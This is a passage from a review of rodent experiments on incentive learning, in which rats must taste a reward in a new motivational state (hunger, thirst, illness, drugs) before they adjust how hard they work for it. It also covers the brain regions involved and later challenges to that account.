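One could explain these results without assuming that the rat knows what the lever produces. During training, the chamber becomes a signal for the solution, and a signal for something good can make an animal more active. If a rat has learned that the solution is worth little when it is not thirsty, the chamber may excite it less after it has had free water. The rat would then press less because it was less active in general.

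Lopez and colleagues tested this explanation in a second experiment with two actions and two outcomes. Some rats first drank maltodextrin on days when they were thirsty and sucrose on days when they were not, and the others had the reverse. While thirsty, the rats then learned to press a lever for one solution and pull a chain for the other. The schedule delivered exactly 15 rewards of each kind per session, so the chamber was an equally good signal for both solutions. Of the 36 rats that started, 12 never learned to pull the chain, which left 24.

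By the end of training, the rats performed the two actions at almost the same rate, making 6.0 responses a minute for the solution they had drunk when not thirsty and 6.2 for the other. The researchers then gave every rat free water and tested both actions together without reward. Throughout the half-hour test, the rats responded less on the action that had produced the solution they had drunk when not thirsty.

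A general loss of excitement would have slowed both actions equally, because the same rat performed them in the same chamber and in the same state. To favour one action, the rat had to know which solution each action produced and that one of those solutions was worth less to it when it was not thirsty. It had learned the first fact during training and the second several days earlier, in a different cage with no lever or chain. The rat must have combined them during the test, so its choice was goal-directed.

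This experiment is also less vulnerable to chance differences between small groups because each rat was compared with itself. A rat that happened to press quickly or slowly therefore did not distort the result.

### Making rats thirstier

Seven years later, Lopez and Paredes-Olay ran the experiment in the opposite direction. Their rats had free access to water while they learned to press, and the researchers then made half of them thirsty for the test. Four rats failed to learn, which left 28 in four groups of seven.

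Thirsty rats that had drunk the solution while thirsty pressed the lever more than the other three groups. Thirsty rats that had drunk it only when they were not thirsty pressed no faster than rats that were not thirsty during the test. Like Balleine's hungry rats, these rats did not work harder when their need was greater, even though the solution would have satisfied it.

The experienced thirsty rats had also pressed fastest at the end of training, at 6.2 presses a minute, and the inexperienced thirsty rats slowest, at 4.2. This earlier difference could have carried over into the test, but the researchers adjusted statistically for each rat's training rate and found that it did not explain the result.

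When the lever delivered the solution again, both thirsty groups pressed much faster than the groups with free water, and earlier experience no longer made a reliable difference. Drinking the solution while thirsty had not permanently made it more rewarding, since the inexperienced rats wanted it just as much once they had tasted it in that state.

In another experiment, 16 rats pressed one lever for sucrose and another for maltodextrin. When thirsty, they favoured the lever for the solution they had previously drunk while thirsty, so each action again depended on its own outcome.

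### A separate value for each state

The rats in these experiments might keep a single value for each reward, *V*(solution), and update it every time they consume that reward. Or they might learn a separate value for the reward in each state, *V*(solution, thirsty) and *V*(solution, not thirsty).

The order of events in the 1992 thirst experiment helps to decide between these possibilities. The Low/Low rats first drank the solution when they were not thirsty, then earned it over four training sessions while thirsty, so their most recent experience was of a valuable drink. If they had kept a single value and updated it with each drink, that value would have been high by the test, and they should have pressed about as much as the High/Low rats. Instead, their pressing fell to 40 percent of its training level. They had evidently kept what they learned about the solution when not thirsty, and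 used it when they were in that state again.

In the Low/High rats, too, learning a low value for the solution in one state did not lower the value they used in the other. These rats had learned that the solution was worth relatively little when they were not thirsty, but this did not reduce their pressing when they were thirsty.

Dickinson and Balleine's theory of incentive learning builds on this pattern. As Lopez and Paredes-Olay describe it, the rat learns what its action produces, and separately learns that the internal sensations of a need predict how rewarding a particular outcome will be. Hunger or thirst then works partly as a cue for which learned value to use, much as a signal light might indicate which of two levers will deliver a reward.

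Some effects of earlier thirst do not depend on whether the animal is thirsty when tested. Lopez and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment by Revusky (1968), in which rats came to drink relatively more of a flavoured solution if they had previously drunk it when very thirsty. This preference was the same whether or not they were thirsty during the test. It is unclear why the results differ, but Revusky measured how much the rats drank, while the later experiments measured how hard rats worked for a drink that was not yet in front of them.

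If value depends on the state in which the rat learned it, a rat that has eaten a food both when hungry and when full can adjust as soon as its hunger changes. A rat that has never eaten the food in its current state relies on the value it learned in another state. It will therefore work too hard for the food when full if it has eaten it only when hungry, and not hard enough when hungry if it has eaten it only when full.

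The fed rat's persistence is therefore less general than it first appears. Laboratory rats eat the same dry food every day, and the experimenter controls when they first taste anything else. Animals that regularly eat the same foods at different levels of hunger would have fewer gaps in their experience of what those foods are worth at each level. They should mostly show a mismatch between learned value and current need with unfamiliar foods, or when they experience a need for the first time.

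### Beyond hunger and thirst

The same dependence on experience appears when rats work to avoid something rather than to get a reward. Hendersen and Graham (1979), whose work Lopez and colleagues discuss, taught rats in a hot environment to avoid the heat from a lamp. They then tested the rats in the cold, where a heat lamp should be welcome. The rats avoided it as much as before unless the researchers had previously exposed them to the lamp in the cold, without requiring them to do anything.

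Niv, Dayan and Joel (2014), in *The Effects of Motivation on Extensively Trained Behavior*, include this experiment in a list of cases in which a change of need alters moderately trained actions only after the animal has experienced the outcome in its new state. The list also covers changes from hunger to thirst, between hunger and satiety in both directions, and from thirst to satiety. Rats can adjust to a change from thirst to hunger without special experience, but this may be because they have already had that experience. Niv and colleagues note that thirsty rats eat less of their dry food, so a rat short of water for long enough also becomes hungry.

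Burton and Balleine extend the range to sexual rewards, rewards whose value has been changed by drugs, and food that an animal has learned to associate with illness. Other researchers have disputed whether an animal always needs to taste the food again in the case of illness.

Hutcheson, Everitt and colleagues (2001), in *The role of withdrawal in heroin addiction*, trained rats to work for heroin and then tested them during withdrawal. Withdrawal increased the rats' efforts to obtain heroin only if they had previously taken it in that state. This finding qualifies the common view that people addicted to opiates seek the drug to escape withdrawal. It suggests that the discomfort of withdrawal makes an animal seek the drug only after it has learned that the drug is worth more in that state.

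Some evidence suggests that even basic responses to hunger need experience. Burton and Balleine describe work by Changizi and colleagues (2002), who found that young rats deprived of food did not look for it unless they had already eaten while deprived. The same was true of water and thirst. Moll (1964) found that young rats deprived of food for the first time then ate too little to make up for it, but ate more as they gained experience. Burton and Balleine treat this as an earlier kind of learning, in which a rat first links the taste of a food to the need it satisfies. An adult rat has already learned this about its ordinary food, but it must still learn what a particular reward is worth in a particular state before it adjusts how hard it works for that reward.

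## What does the rat learn when it tastes the food again?

Eating a pellet on a full stomach changes how hard a rat later works for pellets. Burton and Balleine explain this as a sequence of steps. Hunger lowers the threshold at which the rat's nervous system responds to nutrients, but the nervous system has no nutrients to respond to until the rat eats. A pellet then produces an emotional response, strong in a hungry rat and weak in a full one. The rat associates this response with the pellet's taste, smell and texture, which gives the pellet a new incentive value. When the rat returns to the lever, it combines that value with its knowledge that pressing produces pellets.

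On this account, the rat's memory of the pellet is linked only to the emotional response the rat had when it last ate the pellet in a given state, not directly to the systems that regulate hunger. A change in hunger therefore doesn't alter the memory until the rat eats the pellet again and has a new response.

Part of this sequence is easy to observe. Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2009) note in *Distinct opioid circuits determine the palatability and the desirability of rewarding events* that going without food makes people rate food as more pleasant, and that in rats it changes the rhythm of licking and increases positive facial reactions to food. But nobody can observe a rat registering its own reaction, so the evidence for that step has to come from experiments that change the reaction and then measure lever pressing.

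### A single bout of illness

The philosophy course notes *Preference vs Aversion* retell a story in which Dickinson ate watermelon for the first time and fell mildly ill soon afterwards when he drank red wine. He woke the next day thirsty enough to walk back to the melon stall. He discovered that he had an aversion to the fruit only when he saw it again and took a bite.

The second melon did not make him ill, so the aversion must have formed the day before. Yet he set out for the stall as though he still liked watermelon. Psychologists had two accounts of how illness lowers a food's value, and only one easily fits this sequence.

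According to the signalling account, an animal that falls ill after eating a food learns that the food predicts illness. If it also knows that pressing a lever produces that food, it knows enough to stop pressing. The two-step account, which Balleine and Dickinson derived from the work of the psychologist John Garcia, holds that illness first creates a latent aversion, in which the food becomes connected with the bodily processes that the illness set off but the animal has not yet felt any effect. When the animal next tastes the food, this connection produces an unpleasant reaction, and experiencing that reaction lowers the food's incentive value.

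The two accounts make different predictions about an animal that has been ill once and has not tasted the food since. Balleine and Dickinson tested such animals in a 1991 paper, *Instrumental performance following reinforcer devaluation depends upon incentive learning*. Balleine and colleagues later wrote that thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose in a single session and then received an injection of lithium chloride. One group received it immediately, and the other after a delay too long to give them an aversion to the sucrose. According to lecture slides titled *Motivational States*, which quote the paper, some rats from each group then drank sucrose before the extinction test, while the others drank water.

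Pressing fell only in the rats that received the immediate injection and then tasted sucrose again. The rats that drank water after an immediate injection had been just as ill at the same moment, but they kept pressing. If they had learned that sucrose predicts illness, they should have stopped too. The rats with delayed injections also drank more sucrose and did not slow down, so drinking it was not enough by itself to reduce pressing.

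A single injection seems to have created an aversion even in the rats that drank water, because visits to the magazine fell after an immediate injection whether or not the rats had tasted sucrose again. Balleine and Dickinson acknowledged that their account did not explain why lever pressing fell only after re-exposure while magazine visits fell without it. They suggested that the visits were Pavlovian responses and followed different rules from lever pressing.

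Balleine and Dickinson obtained the lever-pressing result in several experiments, although the American psychologist Robert Rescorla later found that rats worked less after a single pairing of food with illness, even without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues returned to the question in 2005 with rats that had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. An injection made eight rats ill immediately after they earned sucrose this way and another eight ill six hours later. In an extinction test the next day, the two groups performed the first action equally often. In a second experiment, every rat had the immediate injection, and those that drank sucrose again before the test performed the first action less than those that drank water.

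The 2005 experiments also included a session in which the rats could earn sucrose again. The rats that had been ill immediately after sucrose began the session at about the same rate as the others, then quickly slowed down. The two-step account predicts this, because these rats were now tasting the sucrose and could find out that they disliked it.

The account also explains why Adams and Dickinson did not need a separate re-exposure. They paired the food with illness several times, so their rats tasted it again after first becoming ill.

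Rats apply the values they learn through hunger and thirst only in the state in which they learned them. Balleine and Dickinson reported in 1992 that learning after illness did not depend in this way on the rat's motivational state during re-exposure. This difference makes sense, because a food that causes nausea is a poor choice at any level of hunger.

### Changing the reaction with drugs

If the rat's reaction to a food sets the food's value, a drug that alters the reaction should also alter the value. Balleine, Garner and Dickinson (1995) tested this with the anti-nausea drug ondansetron. Thirsty rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sucrose and the other for a salty solution. The researchers then made the rats ill with lithium chloride. Afterwards, the rats tasted both solutions again, one after an injection of ondansetron and the other after an inactive injection.

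In the extinction test, the rats favoured the action that had produced the solution they had tasted under ondansetron. They had earned both solutions in the same session, before the same bout of illness, so the two aversions should have been about equally strong. The difference arose when the rats tasted the solutions again. They felt less nausea under ondansetron, so they apparently had less reason to lower that solution's value.

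The rats' preference for one action over the other is hard to reconcile with the signalling account. Ondansetron did not change whether a solution had come before illness, so a rat that treated the solutions as warnings would have learned the same thing about both. Every rat experienced both treatments, so a general effect of the drug on activity cannot explain this preference.

Drugs can also raise a food's value. Benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety, increase rats' positive reactions to tastes. Balleine, Ball and Dickinson (1994) found that rats that had eaten a food while on the benzodiazepine midazolam later worked harder for that food.

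A hungry rat that eats an unfamiliar food normally learns that the food is worth more when it is hungry than when it is full. Cholecystokinin, a hormone that the gut releases during a meal, helps an animal feel full. Balleine, Davies and Dickinson (1995) found that injecting it before the rat ate weakened this learning.

All three drugs have effects besides changing the reaction to food. Midazolam reduces anxiety, and cholecystokinin can make rats unwell at higher doses, which might lower a food's value in a different way. But the drugs act on different chemical systems, and each changed the food's value in the direction expected from its effect on the reaction, so any alternative explanation would have to account for all three results.

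### Hedonic interface theory

Dickinson and Balleine complained in 1994 that psychologists had no agreed explanation of how hunger and thirst control even simple goal-directed actions. *Preference vs Aversion* calls this an interface problem. If bodily needs and learned values work largely independently, something must explain why animals usually want the foods they need.

In their hedonic interface theory, Dickinson and Balleine propose that pleasure and disgust connect the systems that regulate the body to the values an animal uses in planning. According to the theory, these systems cannot change the values directly, but they can change how pleasant or unpleasant a food is when the animal eats it. The animal attaches this feeling to the food and uses the resulting value when it later decides what to do. Balleine and Dickinson developed the idea in a 1998 chapter, *Consciousness: The interface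 between affect and cognition*, where they give conscious feeling this connecting role.

The theory explains why satiety, illness and midazolam have similar effects even though they act on the body in very different ways. All three can change what an animal experiences when it eats.

The experiments support only the claim that eating a food produces an internal signal that depends on the rat's bodily state, and that the rat uses this signal to update the food's value. Lever presses cannot show whether the rat consciously feels the signal, because a signal from the gut or brainstem could update the value without any feeling, and the rat would behave the same way.

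Research with people gives some reason for caution about Dickinson and Balleine's claim about consciousness. A very brief image of a happy face can change how people respond to a reward even though they report no feeling of pleasure. If people can register something as good without noticing, a rat might too. The theory may still be right about rats, but its claim about consciousness goes further than the devaluation experiments can test.

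### Learning a new value in the amygdala

Researchers can study the proposed steps separately by disabling a brain region while the rat tastes the food, then testing the rat once the region works again. Much of this research concerns the basolateral amygdala, part of a cluster of cells deep in the brain that processes emotionally important events.

Corbit and Balleine (2005), in *Double Dissociation of Basolateral and Central Amygdala Lesions*, damaged either the basolateral amygdala or the neighbouring central nucleus before training rats to press one lever for pellets and another for sucrose. The analysis covered 20 rats with basolateral damage, 10 with central nucleus damage and 10 that had surgery without brain damage. Each rat ate one of the foods freely for an hour, then chose between the levers for ten minutes while neither produced a reward.

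Rats with an intact amygdala and rats with damage to the central nucleus both pressed less for the food they had just eaten. Rats with basolateral damage showed no reliable preference. They had learned to press as quickly as the others, so the damage had not prevented them from learning the task. When the levers delivered food again, these rats gradually began to favour the food they had not just eaten, and their preference was reliable by the last minute of the session.

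The damage was permanent, which makes the result difficult to interpret. These rats might have failed to learn a new value while eating, failed to remember it, or failed to connect it with the right food. The review *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* supports the last explanation, because it describes the region as linking value to the sensory features of a reward. It also reports that neurons in the human basolateral amygdala fired in proportion to how much money people bid for foods shown in pictures.

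Wassum and colleagues used naloxone to disable part of the system for a shorter time. Naloxone blocks the receptors for opioids, including the opioids the brain makes itself. The rats were trained after only two hours without food, so they were not very hungry. They pressed one lever to get access to a second lever, which delivered sucrose. The researchers measured presses on the first lever because earlier experiments had shown that these depend on re-exposure.

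Some rats then went 23 hours without food before receiving 30 free servings of sucrose over 40 minutes. Others received the sucrose after the usual two hours without food. Just before the sucrose, the researchers infused either naloxone or an inactive fluid into one of three brain regions: the basolateral amygdala, the shell of the nucleus accumbens or the ventral pallidum. Other researchers had linked the last two to the pleasure of sweet tastes. The researchers recorded how fast the rats licked, as a measure of how palatable the sucrose was. The next day, they tested the rats' lever pressing for four minutes without the drug or any reward.

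| Region that received naloxone | Rats | Did hungry rats still lick faster? | Did tasting sucrose while hungry still increase later pressing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basolateral amygdala | 26, and 26 more in a replication | Yes | No |
| Nucleus accumbens shell | 16 | No | Yes |
| Ventral pallidum | 18 | No | Yes |

Hungry rats given naloxone in the basolateral amygdala appeared to enjoy the sucrose more than usual but did not work harder for it the next day. They did work harder once the levers delivered sucrose again, so the drug had not caused lasting damage. It apparently stopped them from learning the sucrose's new value but left their reaction to its taste intact.

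The results from the other two regions are hard to reconcile with a simple version of hedonic interface theory. If rats learn a food's value from how much they enjoy eating it, blocking the extra enjoyment should also block the increase in value. But rats that licked no faster when hungry still worked harder the next day. One possible explanation is that licking does not measure the feeling that matters. Wassum and colleagues suggest that another system, perhaps in the hypothalamus and brainstem, sends signals about food separately to the regions that control licking and to the region responsible for learning the food's value. In that case, enjoyment would accompany the learning without causing it.

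The evidence that naloxone prevented faster licking is weaker than the evidence about lever pressing. With the drug in the accumbens, the researchers estimated that hunger was only about twice as likely to have had no effect on licking as to have had one. With the drug in the pallidum, no effect was about three times as likely, and the drug's effect on licking did not differ reliably between hungrier and less hungry rats. The hungry rats may have enjoyed the sucrose a little more than their licking showed.

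Wassum and colleagues also tested whether rats need opioid signals to use a value they have already learned. Some rats tasted sucrose without naloxone, then received the drug in the basolateral amygdala just before the unrewarded test. These rats used the new value normally. The finding counts against the neurologist Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that learning and recalling a value involve similar emotional states. It also helps to explain how a value can outlast a need, since a rat can apparently recall what a food is worth without repeating the reaction that taught it that value.

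Another experiment showed the learning taking place during a session. Eighteen rats worked for sucrose while hungry, as they had during training. Naloxone infused into the basolateral amygdala had no effect for the first four minutes, when the rats received no reward. Once sucrose was available, they slowed down only after about 12 minutes and an average of 24 servings. Their hunger had not changed, so they seem to have needed repeated tastes under the drug to learn a lower value. An infusion into the central nucleus had no such effect.

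In earlier work cited by Wassum and colleagues, Balleine's laboratory found that cells in the basolateral amygdala must make new proteins for this learning to last. For *Instrumental learning enhances the intrinsic excitability of basal amygdala projection neurons* (2026), Wise, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues recorded from slices of the same region after rats had learned to work for reward or had been punished for their actions. Both kinds of training made the neurons easier to excite, which could help them form new connections. The researchers did not change the rats' needs, so their result concerns learning about actions and outcomes more generally.

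### Storing and updating the value

The gustatory insular cortex, which processes taste, may store the values that the amygdala helps rats learn. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation*, a computer modeling paper on these circuits, describes experiments in which damage to this area stopped satiety from affecting rats' choices in an extinction test, where they received no food. Satiety still affected their choices when they received food during the test. Rats with this damage could therefore react to a food's current value as they ate it, but could not recall that value when the food was absent.

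The insular cortex and the basolateral amygdala are strongly connected in both directions. Repeated electrical stimulation of the amygdala lastingly strengthens its connections to the insula, as one would expect if input from the amygdala causes the insula to store a value. The same paper proposes that the nucleus accumbens then uses the stored value to influence action. In support, it cites experiments that damaged the amygdala on one side of the brain and the accumbens on the other. Each rat still had one intact amygdala and one intact accumbens, but the two could not work together normally, and devaluation no longer affected the rat's choices.

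The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, is also involved in updating values, at least in mice. In *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making*, Baltz, Yalcinbas and colleagues (2018) trained mice to press one lever for access to another, which delivered sucrose. Some mice trained after two hours without food, then tasted the sucrose again after 16 hours without food. For others, the order was reversed. Control mice for each group stayed at their original level of hunger.

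The researchers first checked that the mice needed to taste the sucrose. Hungrier mice that spent time in the training chamber without sucrose did not press more the next day, while mice that drank sucrose in their home cages did. Where the mice drank the sucrose made no reliable difference. The mice had therefore learned something about the sucrose, and their increased pressing did not depend on excitement about the chamber.

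Baltz and colleagues then used a drug to quieten genetically modified neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex during the hour when the mice tasted the sucrose. The neurons were working normally again by the next day, when the mice had a five-minute unrewarded test. In the experiment on increased hunger, 17 of the 47 mice both became hungrier and had these neurons quietened.

Hunger made all the mice lick more, whether or not the researchers had quietened the neurons. The next day, however, only the hungrier mice with normal orbitofrontal activity pressed more than before. The treated mice pressed at about their old rate, then sped up when the lever delivered sucrose again. In the experiment on reduced hunger, all the mice licked less, but only those with normal activity later pressed less. The treatment therefore did not simply make mice less active, since it prevented a decrease in pressing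 as well as an increase.

The researchers also tested whether the orbitofrontal cortex is needed at the moment of tasting. In one group of mice, light switched off its output for five seconds whenever a mouse began to drink. Each of these mice had a partner that received the same light at times unrelated to its own drinking. After tasting sucrose when less hungry, the partners reliably reduced their pressing, but the reduction was less clear in the mice whose drinking triggered the light. With only eight pairs, the difference between the groups was not statistically reliable, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that the moment of tasting is critical.

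*Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex dissociates outcome devaluation*, however, tested rats whose orbitofrontal cortex had been damaged before they learned to press a lever for food. After training, either the food they had earned or a different food was paired with illness. The damage did not stop devaluation from reducing lever pressing, and earlier work had found the same when food was devalued by satiety. The rat and mouse experiments differ in more than species. Permanent damage, unlike a temporary treatment, gives other brain regions time to take over. The method of devaluation may matter too, because the mice had to learn what an unchanged solution was worth at a new level of hunger, whereas the rats acquired an aversion. Until someone uses the same procedure in both species, it is unclear how widely the result from mice applies.

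### Learning a value without normal dopamine signalling

Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011) tested whether incentive learning depends on dopamine, a chemical messenger that researchers have long associated with reward. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, they used flupenthixol, a drug that blocks two main types of dopamine receptor.

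They first gave flupenthixol to 16 rats that had learned to press a lever for sucrose and, separately, that a sound signalled sucrose. Without the drug, the sound made the rats press more and visit the magazine more often, even though neither response produced sucrose during the test. The drug abolished both effects. It also made the rats less active in general. However, how often a rat normally pressed did not predict how strongly the sound affected it, so the researchers thought reduced activity was unlikely to explain the result.

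A second experiment used two groups of 16 rats, trained after three hours without food. They tasted sucrose again after 23 hours without food, when one group was given flupenthixol and the other an inactive injection. For comparison, each rat also tasted it after the usual three hours. Hunger increased magazine visits only in the rats given the inactive injection, but it made both groups lick faster.

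The next day, without the drug, both groups pressed more if they had tasted the sucrose while hungry. In the researchers' analysis, the data were more than three times as likely if flupenthixol had no effect on this pressing as if it had one. The rats had apparently learned the sucrose's new value while the drug was blocking their dopamine receptors.

Dickinson and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2000, but their rats had tasted the rewards several times under the drug, so repeated experience might have made up for slower learning. The rats in the 2011 experiment had only one session with the sucrose at the higher level of hunger, which makes that explanation less likely. Wassum and colleagues caution that they tested the rats soon after the injection, when the drug might not yet have reached its full effect. The dose was enough to stop hunger from increasing magazine visits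 during the same session, but a stronger dose might be needed to change licking.

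## When does a change of need alter behaviour at once?

Rats that Balleine had trained hungry kept pressing the lever for pellets when he tested them fed, but they stopped going to the magazine. Rats that had learned to press when they were not hungry pressed slowly when tested hungry, but visited the magazine often. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* quotes this description from a 2002 review by Dickinson and Balleine. None of these rats had eaten the pellets at their new level of hunger, so the change in hunger had altered their magazine visits at once but not their lever pressing.

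This is awkward for the theory of incentive learning, because pushing through the magazine flap is also a learned way of getting food. If a rat must taste a pellet in its new state before it adjusts its pressing, it should need the same experience before it adjusts how often it pushes the flap.

Dickinson and Balleine usually answer that magazine visits are Pavlovian responses, which hunger affects directly. But the flap also differs from the lever in simpler ways. It is closer to the food in distance and time, and it may smell of food.

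### One action after another

In 1995 Balleine, Dickinson and two colleagues removed the flap. Lever pressing then changed as soon as the rats' hunger changed, without any re-exposure. Balleine and colleagues, who describe this result in their 2005 paper, think the important difference is where an action comes in the sequence that leads to food. Without the flap, pressing the lever is the last thing the rat has to do before the food arrives, whereas with it the rat must still push the flap after pressing.

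The 1995 team tested this idea by requiring rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for each pellet. Some rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain, and others did the reverse. The magazine had no flap. The researchers then let the rats fill up on their ordinary food and tested them without reward. The fed rats performed the second action less but kept performing the first. Those that had already eaten the pellets while full also performed the first action less, but this experience did not reduce the second action any further.

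Smell cannot easily explain this, because the lever was the first action for some rats and the second for others, and lever pressing depended on re-exposure in only one of those positions.

Balleine and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2005 experiments with illness, in which rats performed the first action less only if they had drunk sucrose again. In the first experiment, the rats learned the sequence over 15 sessions with water as the reward. They then earned sucrose in a single half-hour session, performing each action about six times a minute.

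The rats had learned the order of the two actions. They were most likely to perform the second action within two seconds of the first, but performing the second had no consistent effect on when they next performed the first. In the extinction test, rats that had become ill immediately after drinking sucrose performed the second action less than those that had become ill six hours after drinking it. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

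In the second experiment, the re-exposed rats drank 30 small servings of sucrose in the chamber, with the lever and chain removed, while the others drank water.

| What changed before the test | Second action, without re-exposure | First action, without re-exposure | First action, after re-exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger removed (1995) | Fell | Did not fall | Fell |
| Illness after sucrose (2005) | Fell | Did not fall | Fell |

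In a later session, when the rats could earn sucrose again, both groups slowed down on both actions to a similar degree. This counts against the possibility that the rats that drank water had performed the first action more often only because they had a weaker aversion to sucrose.

### Why the last action might be different

In the 2005 experiment, drinking sucrose again reduced the first action, which suggests that rats connect that action with the reward. The rats drank the sucrose with no lever or chain present, so they had no chance to learn anything new about either action. If they performed the first action only because it led to the second, drinking the sucrose should not have reduced it.

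Another possibility is that a rat's idea of the reward becomes clearer as the rat gets closer to it. The first action might bring to mind only a vague idea of something good, so a change in the value of sucrose in particular would affect that action less. Balleine and colleagues point out that this explains the first experiment better than the second, because it is unclear why tasting sucrose again should make the rat's idea of it clearer.

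Balleine suggested a more detailed version in 2001. The second action may become linked to the most noticeable features of the reward, such as a strong sweet taste, and the first action to less noticeable ones. Illness would mainly affect the noticeable features. When the rat tastes the sucrose again, it experiences both kinds of feature together, and the less noticeable ones become unpleasant too. This explanation fits both experiments, but neither tested its assumption about which features are linked to which action.

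Balleine and colleagues also offer a Pavlovian explanation, in which separate processes control the two actions. A lever that the rat presses just before getting sucrose also signals sucrose, and seeing it may excite the rat. Illness removes this excitement at once. The first action is too far from the reward to be affected by the excitement, so it depends on the incentive value the rat has learned by drinking sucrose.

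Two other experiments support this explanation. Corbit and Balleine (2003) trained rats on a sequence of two actions and, separately, taught them that a signal meant food. The signal increased only the second action, while re-exposure changed only the first. Corbit, Muir and Balleine (2001) damaged two neighbouring parts of the nucleus accumbens. Damage to the outer part, the shell, stopped signals from increasing lever pressing but left devaluation effective, while damage to the inner part, the core, did the opposite.

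These results make it likely that signals and learned values affect actions separately. They do not show that rats perform the second action less after devaluation because a signal has lost its influence. Re-exposure did not reduce the second action any further, which is a little odd because that action is closest to the reward and a rat should easily learn what it produces. The rats may already have been performing that action so little that a further drop was hard to detect.

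### Rescorla's challenge

Rescorla's experiments of 1992 and 1994 directly challenged the claim that a rat must taste a devalued food before it will work less for that food. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for a sucrose solution. Rescorla then paired one reward with illness once and did not let the rats taste it again. When the rats could choose between the lever and the chain, with neither producing a reward, they favoured the action that had produced the other reward.

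According to the two-step account of taste aversion, these rats should not yet have known that they disliked the food. A general loss of appetite or energy cannot explain the result either, because it would have reduced both actions.

Balleine and colleagues reply that Rescorla's apparatus had no flap, so pressing and pulling were the last actions before the reward. In the experiments with sequences, the last action is the one that changes at once. The Pavlovian explanation can also account for the rats' choice. The lever signalled one food and the chain the other, so an aversion to pellets would have made only the pellet lever less exciting.

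This reply came after the result, but it does not depend on Rescorla's experiments alone. When the 1995 team removed the flap from their own chambers, an action that had needed re-exposure no longer did. However, that experiment changed the rats' hunger, and the 2005 experiments used illness with a sequence of two actions. The most direct test would be to repeat Rescorla's procedure with a flap in front of the food and see whether his effect disappears.

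Even if the reply is right, it narrows the theory. Lopez and Paredes-Olay concluded in 1999 that actions are not sensitive to a change in a reward's value until the animal has consumed the reward at its new value. Rescorla's rats did not need that experience, and neither did the rats in the 1995 experiment once the flap was removed. The conclusion holds better for actions at least one step away from the reward.

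A more recent experiment fits the same pattern, though not perfectly. Sommer, Münster and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Motivational Downshifts on Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Rats*, trained 23 hungry rats to press one lever for pellets and another for sucrose, both delivered into a cup between the levers. After a day of unlimited ordinary food, the rats pressed the levers and visited the cup less in a test where neither lever produced anything. But these rats had already eaten their fill of both rewards earlier in the experiment, so they could have learned then what the rewards were worth when they were full.

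Sommer and colleagues gave a second group of rats a drug that blocks the effects of ghrelin, a hormone that promotes hunger. These rats also pressed less, even though they had eaten only ordinary food under the drug, never the pellets or sucrose. The researchers suggest that a loss of hunger may reduce motivation in general, which is close to Hull's view.

### Experience the experimenter did not arrange

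In some apparent exceptions, the rat may already have learned the reward's value in its new state, either before the experiment or during it, without the experimenter intending this. The action's position in a sequence may then have nothing to do with the result.

Shipley and Colwill's thirsty rats are one possible case, since their 8 percent sucrose solution may have tasted enough like water for them to know its value already. Shipley and Colwill also let some rats drink the sucrose while thirsty before the test, and this did not strengthen their preference. One would expect this result whether the rats had already learned all they needed from water or thirst set the value of a drink directly, so it does not favour either view.

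In an earlier experiment by Dickinson and Dawson, the sucrose tasted less like water, and rats adjusted to thirst only after drinking it while thirsty. Drinking water while thirsty was not enough. Dickinson and Balleine found that when the solution was diluted, rats did not need to drink it while thirsty first. Together, these results suggest that rats apply what they know about water only to drinks that closely resemble it.

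Dickinson's group reported another exception in 1990. They trained thirsty rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sucrose solution and the other for salty water. Both are drinks, but only sucrose is also food. In a test without rewards, hungry rats favoured the action that had produced sucrose, while rats that were still thirsty showed no such preference. The change from thirst to hunger had therefore affected the rats' choice at once, unlike the change from hunger to thirst in Dickinson and Dawson's experiments.

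The researchers attributed the difference to thirsty rats usually being somewhat hungry too. Each time these rats earned sucrose during training, they learned what it was worth to a hungry animal. Hungry rats with unlimited water, however, have no reason to be thirsty.

This explanation is plausible, but it raises a question about the experiments on thirst. If thirsty rats are also hungry, those that drank a sugary or starchy solution while thirsty may have learned its value as food rather than as a drink. Lopez and Paredes-Olay considered this possibility for their own rats, but pointed out that when the lever delivered the solution again, rats with free access to water pressed less than thirsty rats, so the solution's value did not depend on its food content alone. This shows that thirst mattered while the rats were drinking, but it is less clear what the experienced rats had learned beforehand.

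### Eating one food until full

A rat that has just eaten its fill of pellets presses less for them, even without separate re-exposure. On Dickinson and Balleine's theory, the rat still learns the pellets' lower value through experience, because during the meal it tastes the last ones when they are no longer very pleasant. Burton and Balleine accordingly include satiety among the treatments that work only through contact with the food, citing experiments that Balleine and Dickinson published in 1998.

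A comparison with Balleine's fed rats seems at first to support this. Those rats were full of ordinary food and kept pressing for pellets, whereas rats that are full of pellets press less. Only the second group has eaten pellets while full.

The comparison is confounded because an animal that has eaten a lot of one food also tires of that food in particular, which is why a person who has finished a large main course may still want dessert. A rat full of pellets has therefore lost interest in pellets for a reason that does not apply to a rat full of ordinary food. This loss of interest might reduce its pressing directly, without any learning. That possibility is difficult to test because a rat cannot tire of the taste of pellets without tasting them.

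How long the effect lasts might help identify its cause. In *A time course analysis of satiety-induced instrumental outcome devaluation*, rats learned two actions for two foods and then had unlimited access to one of the foods for an hour. Whether tested immediately or two hours later, they ate less of that food and worked less for it. They may have been using a value retained from the meal, or they may have worked less because their appetite for the food was still low. If they had still worked less after their appetite for it returned, that would have been good evidence for a retained value.

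### Working for salt before ever needing it

Earlier experience is a much less likely explanation when the need is new to the animal. Ordinary laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so a laboratory rat may never run short of it. Experimenters can create the need quickly with drugs and see what the rat does before it has tasted salt in that state.

In an early experiment of this kind, Krieckhaus and Wolf (1968) trained thirsty rats to press a lever for a drink. The drink contained sodium, the part of salt the body needs, for some rats but not for others. The rats had no particular need for sodium at this stage. The researchers later gave them that need and returned them to the lever, which now produced nothing. Rats that had earned the sodium solution pressed more than the others.

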